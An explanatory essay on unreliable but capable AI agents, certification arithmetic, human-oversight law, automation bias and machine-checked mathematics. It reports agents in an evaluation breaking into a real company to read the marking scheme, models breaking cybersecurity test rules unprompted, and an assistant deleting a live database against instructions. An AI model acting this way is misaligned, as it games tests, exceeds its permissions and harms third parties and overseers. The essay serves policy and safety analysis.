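These agents were capable enough to break into a real company's systems, and hundreds of them worked towards the same end for up to three days, although research had found agents to be poor at coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how alignment can break down when large groups of agents interact without tight control. People at OpenAI were running the evaluation, but they did not prevent the attack.

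On the other hand, success by 700 agents reveals little about how reliable any one of them was. With that many working on a problem and sharing what they learn, most can fail without affecting the result. The attack also showed very poor judgement. A person taking a test would normally understand that breaking into another company to study the marking scheme was unacceptable. The intrusion is a fairly good example of the Golem Problem, since it used great technical skill for a pointless goal.

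The case is evidence against calling such agents weak, though they may still be unreliable. It also shows that unreliable agents can be dangerous if they aren't weak. The argument that complex plans fail assumes that one broken step ruins the whole plan, which isn't true of a large group of agents that can keep trying.

Smaller violations are common. The Decoder reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study broke the rules of cybersecurity tests unprompted, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it broke the rules, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. If so, more capable agents may break rules just as often and do more damage when they do.

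### When a weakness disappears suddenly

People can come to depend on a weakness in AI without deciding to. A bank may spend little on monitoring because few criminals have the skill to attack it. A regulator may approve an agent partly because the agent could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Both would be exposed if the weakness disappeared.

On long tasks, this can happen quickly even if AI improves gradually. The table shows how often an agent would complete the 32-step break-in if it never recovered from an error.

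| Success rate on each step | Success rate on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent goes from almost always failing at a whole task to usually succeeding when its success rate on each step rises by nine percentage points. The change would come even sooner if the agent could retry a few times.

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was at least as abrupt. Sol never solved Zero Energy, while Astra solved it in every completed run. A weakness can also disappear without a new product release. AISI got its improved results for Claude Mythos Preview from a later version of the same model, and warned that such updates can meaningfully change its estimates.

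Tests can miss a change like this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so those tests hid how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks. Newer, harder tests revealed the gap.

Partial scores can give earlier warning. Before any model had completed the 32-step break-in, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Morris and colleagues also recommend tracking which abilities are improving fastest, so that governments can strengthen infrastructure such as power grids and banks before an attack becomes possible.

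The longer a weakness in AI agents lasts, the more dangerous its disappearance could be. After two years of unreliable agents, most organisations would still have their old defences and people who knew how to use them. After twenty, they might have designed their staffing, insurance and security around what agents could not do. The Government Office for Science had a similar concern about Slow Burn. People in a jagged-capability world would therefore need to keep preparing for agents to become reliable, even after many years in which that seemed unnecessary.

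### Defences that fall behind

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, but uneven AI may help attackers first. An attacker knows immediately whether a break-in has worked, while a defender who sees nothing unusual can't tell whether the network is safe or the intruder is well hidden. AI can therefore practise attack more easily than defence, because success is easier to check automatically.

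Defenders also have to act on systems that people are using. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be very useful for finding suspicious activity, but a hospital could not let it disconnect equipment every time it flagged a possible intruder.

SecurityBrief reports that leading models fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders in a benchmark from Simbian, a security company. The benchmark used records of real activity instead of prepared questions. But Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject, and the result doesn't show how well the same models would help a human security team.

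Defenders can also benefit from retries when they look for flaws in their own systems, because a failed search does no harm. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to examine a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. AI may therefore be good at finding flaws long before anyone can trust it to respond to a live attack.

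Finding a flaw is useful only if someone repairs it in time. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them properly. Haigh acknowledges that this advice isn't new but says it has become more urgent.

Defenders have less and less time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and developers can't recall them. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a downloadable model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that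 its estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Even a seven-month gap could easily be too short for a hospital to replace equipment that it can no longer update.

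## Institutions for AI that cannot be left alone

If AI agents stayed unreliable for decades, societies would need ways to decide which tasks an agent may do alone, make sure someone really checks the rest, and settle who pays when an error gets through. As of December 2026, some laws for this already exist, but their main duties do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

### Certifying an agent for one task

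A regulator could approve an agent for a single kind of task, such as paying salaries under standard contracts, instead of for work in general. It would first have to limit how often the agent may fail, as older industries do for their systems. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the strictest grade of industrial safety system must keep the chance of a dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. The industrial limit depends on how often the system has to act, but 1 in 100,000 is a convenient target for the arithmetic.

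Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives, for small p:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The next table applies this to several targets. The costs assume $5 per agent run and $80 per specialist check of the result, as in the earlier delegation example.

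| Target failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125 (0.8%) | 375 | $32,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $255,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $25.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $255 million |

In the delegation example, leaving the agent unattended became the cheapest choice once its failure rate fell to about 0.8%. A firm could afford to test each new model for that rate. Certification becomes difficult when a single failure could be ruinous, because the acceptable failure rate is then much lower.

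A good agent can also fail a strict test through bad luck. If the target is 1 failure in 100,000 trials and the agent's true rate is 1 in 300,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the target. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. Two failures in 630,000 trials are as good evidence that an agent meets the target as none in 300,000, and this agent would pass a 630,000-trial test that allows two failures about 65% of the time.

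Testing an aircraft design for three billion hours would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years, so engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. They design aircraft so that several parts would have to fail at once to cause a crash. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator also requires flight-critical software to run in exactly the same way every time.

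These methods are hard to apply to agents, which vary from one run to the next and often share the same weaknesses. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, and a second agent checks its work. If the checker misses one failure in 1,000, one task in a million ends in an unnoticed failure. But if both agents run the same model, the checker might miss one failure in ten because it shares the first agent's weaknesses, and the rate would then be one in 10,000.

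A certificate would also go out of date quickly. Two new versions of Claude Fable appeared between July and November 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview changed with a later version. A strict regulator would have to require each new version to repeat the whole test, or make firms keep using an older one that had passed. An older version might be adequate for payroll, but the work changes too, and trials on last year's tax rules are weak evidence of how an agent will handle this year's. No number of trials can show how an agent handles a kind of case that the testers left out.

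### Staged use and shared records

Ordinary use can provide far more trials than a laboratory could run. A firm might start by having a clerk approve every payslip an agent prepares. Later the clerk might check one in ten, and the agent might make payments below $1,000 on its own. The payment limit caps the damage from a single error, which a record of past successes cannot do.

A firm that issues 10,000 payslips a month would need two and a half years to collect 300,000 cases. If a hundred such firms used the same version of an agent and pooled their records, they would need about nine days. This is a strong argument for a shared register of incidents, but a case without a reported failure is not always a success. If people notice only some failures, the bound becomes:

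95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / (n × share of failures that someone notices)

With 300,000 apparently clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 50,000 if people notice half the failures, but it weakens to 1 in 1,000 if they notice 1% of them. Staged use is therefore good evidence about missing salaries, which employees report at once, but poor evidence about small overpayments.

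Firms may also prefer to keep their failures private. Rabanser and colleagues cite news reports about a Replit programming assistant that deleted a live database against instructions and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Many less newsworthy failures probably never reach outsiders. A regulator could require firms to report failures, as aviation authorities do for serious incidents.

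If a hundred firms use the same version, they could all suffer the same failure on the same day. Staging would therefore have to limit how many firms adopt a new version at once, as well as what each copy may do.

### What the law requires of a supervisor

Where agents can't meet a failure target, people have to check their work. The best-known legal duty to do so is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the people overseeing such a system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override its decisions and stop it.

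The European Commission's *Article 14* also says that supervisors should be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. This is a modest requirement, since a person can know about automation bias and still approve a bad result.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. Systems used in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also lists the 2028 date.

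California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, is a narrower rule about dismissing and disciplining workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may never rely *solely* on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the person cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also notify the worker in writing. The act doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to define it.

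An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors too, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The duty to corroborate is better than a simple signature because it sends the reviewer to personnel files, colleagues or the employee's actual work. But the act also lets the reviewer use the data behind the system's output. If a faulty sensor recorded a warehouse worker as absent, a manager could look at the same record and wrongly confirm the absence.

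### Whether supervisors catch errors

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Experiments support this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the cases right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%.

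Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study was small, and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen in a clinic.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results when the AI was better.

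In a jagged-capability world, AI surpasses every human at some kinds of work. A supervisor who overrides its results there may often replace a right answer with a wrong one. She is more useful when she has information the system lacks, such as that a client has changed their mind. If a rule required her to approve every result, she would spend much of her time on the work where she adds least.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These participants relied less on wrong suggestions than those who received the suggestion with an explanation. They also disliked the most effective designs the most, so an employer would probably have to impose them. Answering first also takes time, which removes part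 of the saving from using AI.

Employers could also test supervisors by planting errors in the work they check. By the same arithmetic used to certify agents, a supervisor who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors very probably misses fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. Real errors would be much less informative, because an agent that fails 2% of the time would produce 30 errors in about 1,500 results, and nobody would know which ones the supervisor had missed. Neither the European nor the Californian law sets a share of errors that supervisors must catch. Setting one would be a fairly simple improvement, although supervisors who expected planted errors might be more careful during tests than on an ordinary day.

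### Auditors and liability

An employer that measures its own supervisors has a reason to report good results. An outside auditor could compare agents' recorded actions with their permissions and check a sample of approved work for missed errors. California has passed a law creating a registry of AI auditors, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. A registry is most useful when paired with standards for what auditors must test and rules about who pays them.

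The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. It also concerns the companies that develop the most advanced models, but the firms that use those models make most of the decisions about leaving an agent alone.

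Liability affects those firms more directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a man who had bought a ticket after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, whether an employee or a program wrote it. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

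If firms had to pay for every error, they would have good reason to find out how often their agents fail. In practice, victims have to notice the error and find it worth pursuing, and few people would go to a tribunal over a small sum.

Liability also weakens when the possible harm exceeds what a firm can pay. Suppose each task carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10,000 per task. A firm with assets of $1 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 per task. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, but insurers need failure rates to set prices, and testing can't easily measure those rates for rare disasters. For such tasks, limiting what the agent may do is probably more dependable than the threat of a lawsuit.

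### Checking mathematics by machine

All these institutions depend on someone who can recognise an error. Errors are easiest to recognise in mathematics, because a program can check a complete proof. Even so, in late 2026 the field received more AI-written work than its experts could read.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The manuscripts form 372 families of related results from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

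The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a machine-checked proof.

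By late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI mathematics had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family of results has one main result, about 215 still lacked such a proof. At a week each, those would occupy one expert for more than four years. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

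Experts have no quick way to check an ordinary written proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in research-level problems is hard to establish without expert review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems says that grading such proofs is laborious and error-prone even for people, and that AI graders aren't accurate enough for advanced material. Epoch AI therefore chose unsolved problems whose answers a program can verify.

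#### What the proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the theorem is true as stated in Lean. A referee then has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which can save a lot of work.

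The check can also be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve its Navier–Stokes problem and 17 to write and verify the formal proof. On those figures, verification added about a fifth to the time. In other fields, few people could check an AI's work so quickly relative to the time the AI spent on it.

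Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a paper's argument can be wrong even when the accompanying Lean proof is valid. Their simple example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have trusted the false argument.

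Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how it changes), while the corresponding Lean result requires five, which makes it weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

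Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than problems no computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't rule out a faithful translation of any particular paper, but it is a reason not to expect a program that guarantees one every time.

#### Bugs in the checker

The checker can be wrong too. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, and published it on 25 July 2026. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July.

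According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have made the kernel accept a proof of anything. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. The developers plan to invest in more independent checkers, which is sensible because a false proof would then have to get past several programs at once. The episode also suggests how models trained to satisfy a checker might find its faults before people do.

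#### What referees still have to judge

Referees also have to decide whether a result is new. According to Scientific American, experts have complained that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Lean cannot detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

It also cannot tell whether a result is interesting or whether anyone can learn from the explanation. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI rubbish, according to Infobae, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had seen cited other work better. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

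Mathematicians have begun to build institutions to handle this volume of work. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI says it consulted the group before the October release.

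Its practice since then has been mixed. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, Hindustan Times reports. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Waiting may prevent an embarrassing error, but five people are very few to check a proof of that length.

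Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked manuscripts first, Infobae reports. Announcing machine-checked work first would be a good general rule. Experts could spend their limited time on what the theorems mean, and the unchecked manuscripts could appear separately, marked as claims.

### Fields without a proof checker

Medicine and law have nothing comparable to Lean. A program can verify that a court case exists and that a quotation from it is accurate, but it can't establish that the case supports a lawyer's argument. It can check that a drug dose is within the permitted range, but that dose may still be wrong for a patient whose notes leave out a kidney problem. These partial checks remove the simplest errors and leave people more time for the rest, but they can also make a bad result look trustworthy.

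PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Another new state law prevents lawyers from handing over core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro. Both put a named person in charge, but if the amount of AI-written work grows as it has in mathematics, that person will have less time for each item. A doctor also can't tell from a label, as Buzzard can, which results a program has already proved.

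Kruer expects only three kinds of firm to use fully autonomous models. The first can tolerate failures, such as firms building prototypes. The second needs models only for a few narrow tasks that already have safeguards, such as customer service. The third already pays for rigorous testing because failure would be disastrous, as in chip design and drug discovery. This fits the certification arithmetic fairly well, because the first can accept loose failure targets, the second can narrow the task, and the third can afford strict tests. But his list could grow if firms divided their work differently. A law firm might have an agent link every claim in a contract review to the exact clause it relies on, so that a program can check the wording and a lawyer has to judge only the interpretation.

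### Published capability profiles

Users and regulators would find much of this easier if they knew in advance where a system was weak. Morris and colleagues propose that developers include a capability profile in the documents they release with each model. They warn that people who see a model's great strengths may overestimate its weakest abilities. A profile could correct that impression and help people choose between models.

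They also suggest tutorials that let new users see a model fail, and having models decline tasks they do badly, recommend another model or add a warning. An agent could use other models' profiles to choose which one to call for help. The potential benefit is large, because in Gans's model, knowing where an AI fails can make an otherwise worthless system useful.

A profile on the usual scale would provide only a little of that. Someone preparing a payroll in two countries learns almost nothing from a high score for reasoning. Morris and colleagues accept that the information may confuse people and recommend comparing benchmark profiles with the strengths and weaknesses that users experience, which could reveal tests that don't resemble real work.

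The most useful entry for deciding whether to leave an agent alone would cover a narrow task and include the number of trials. "No failures in 300 standard payrolls" shows that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A score of 99% sounds similar, but if it came from one failure in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be nearly 5%. The entry should also include the version, the harness, and how serious any failures were.

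Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, as well as those it solved, Infobae reports. This would give mathematicians something close to a capability profile for their field. Companies have little commercial reason to advertise failures, so regulators would probably have to require such lists. The European law may give them a basis for doing so, because supervisors are supposed to understand a system's limitations under Article 14, and they can't unless someone has measured and disclosed them.
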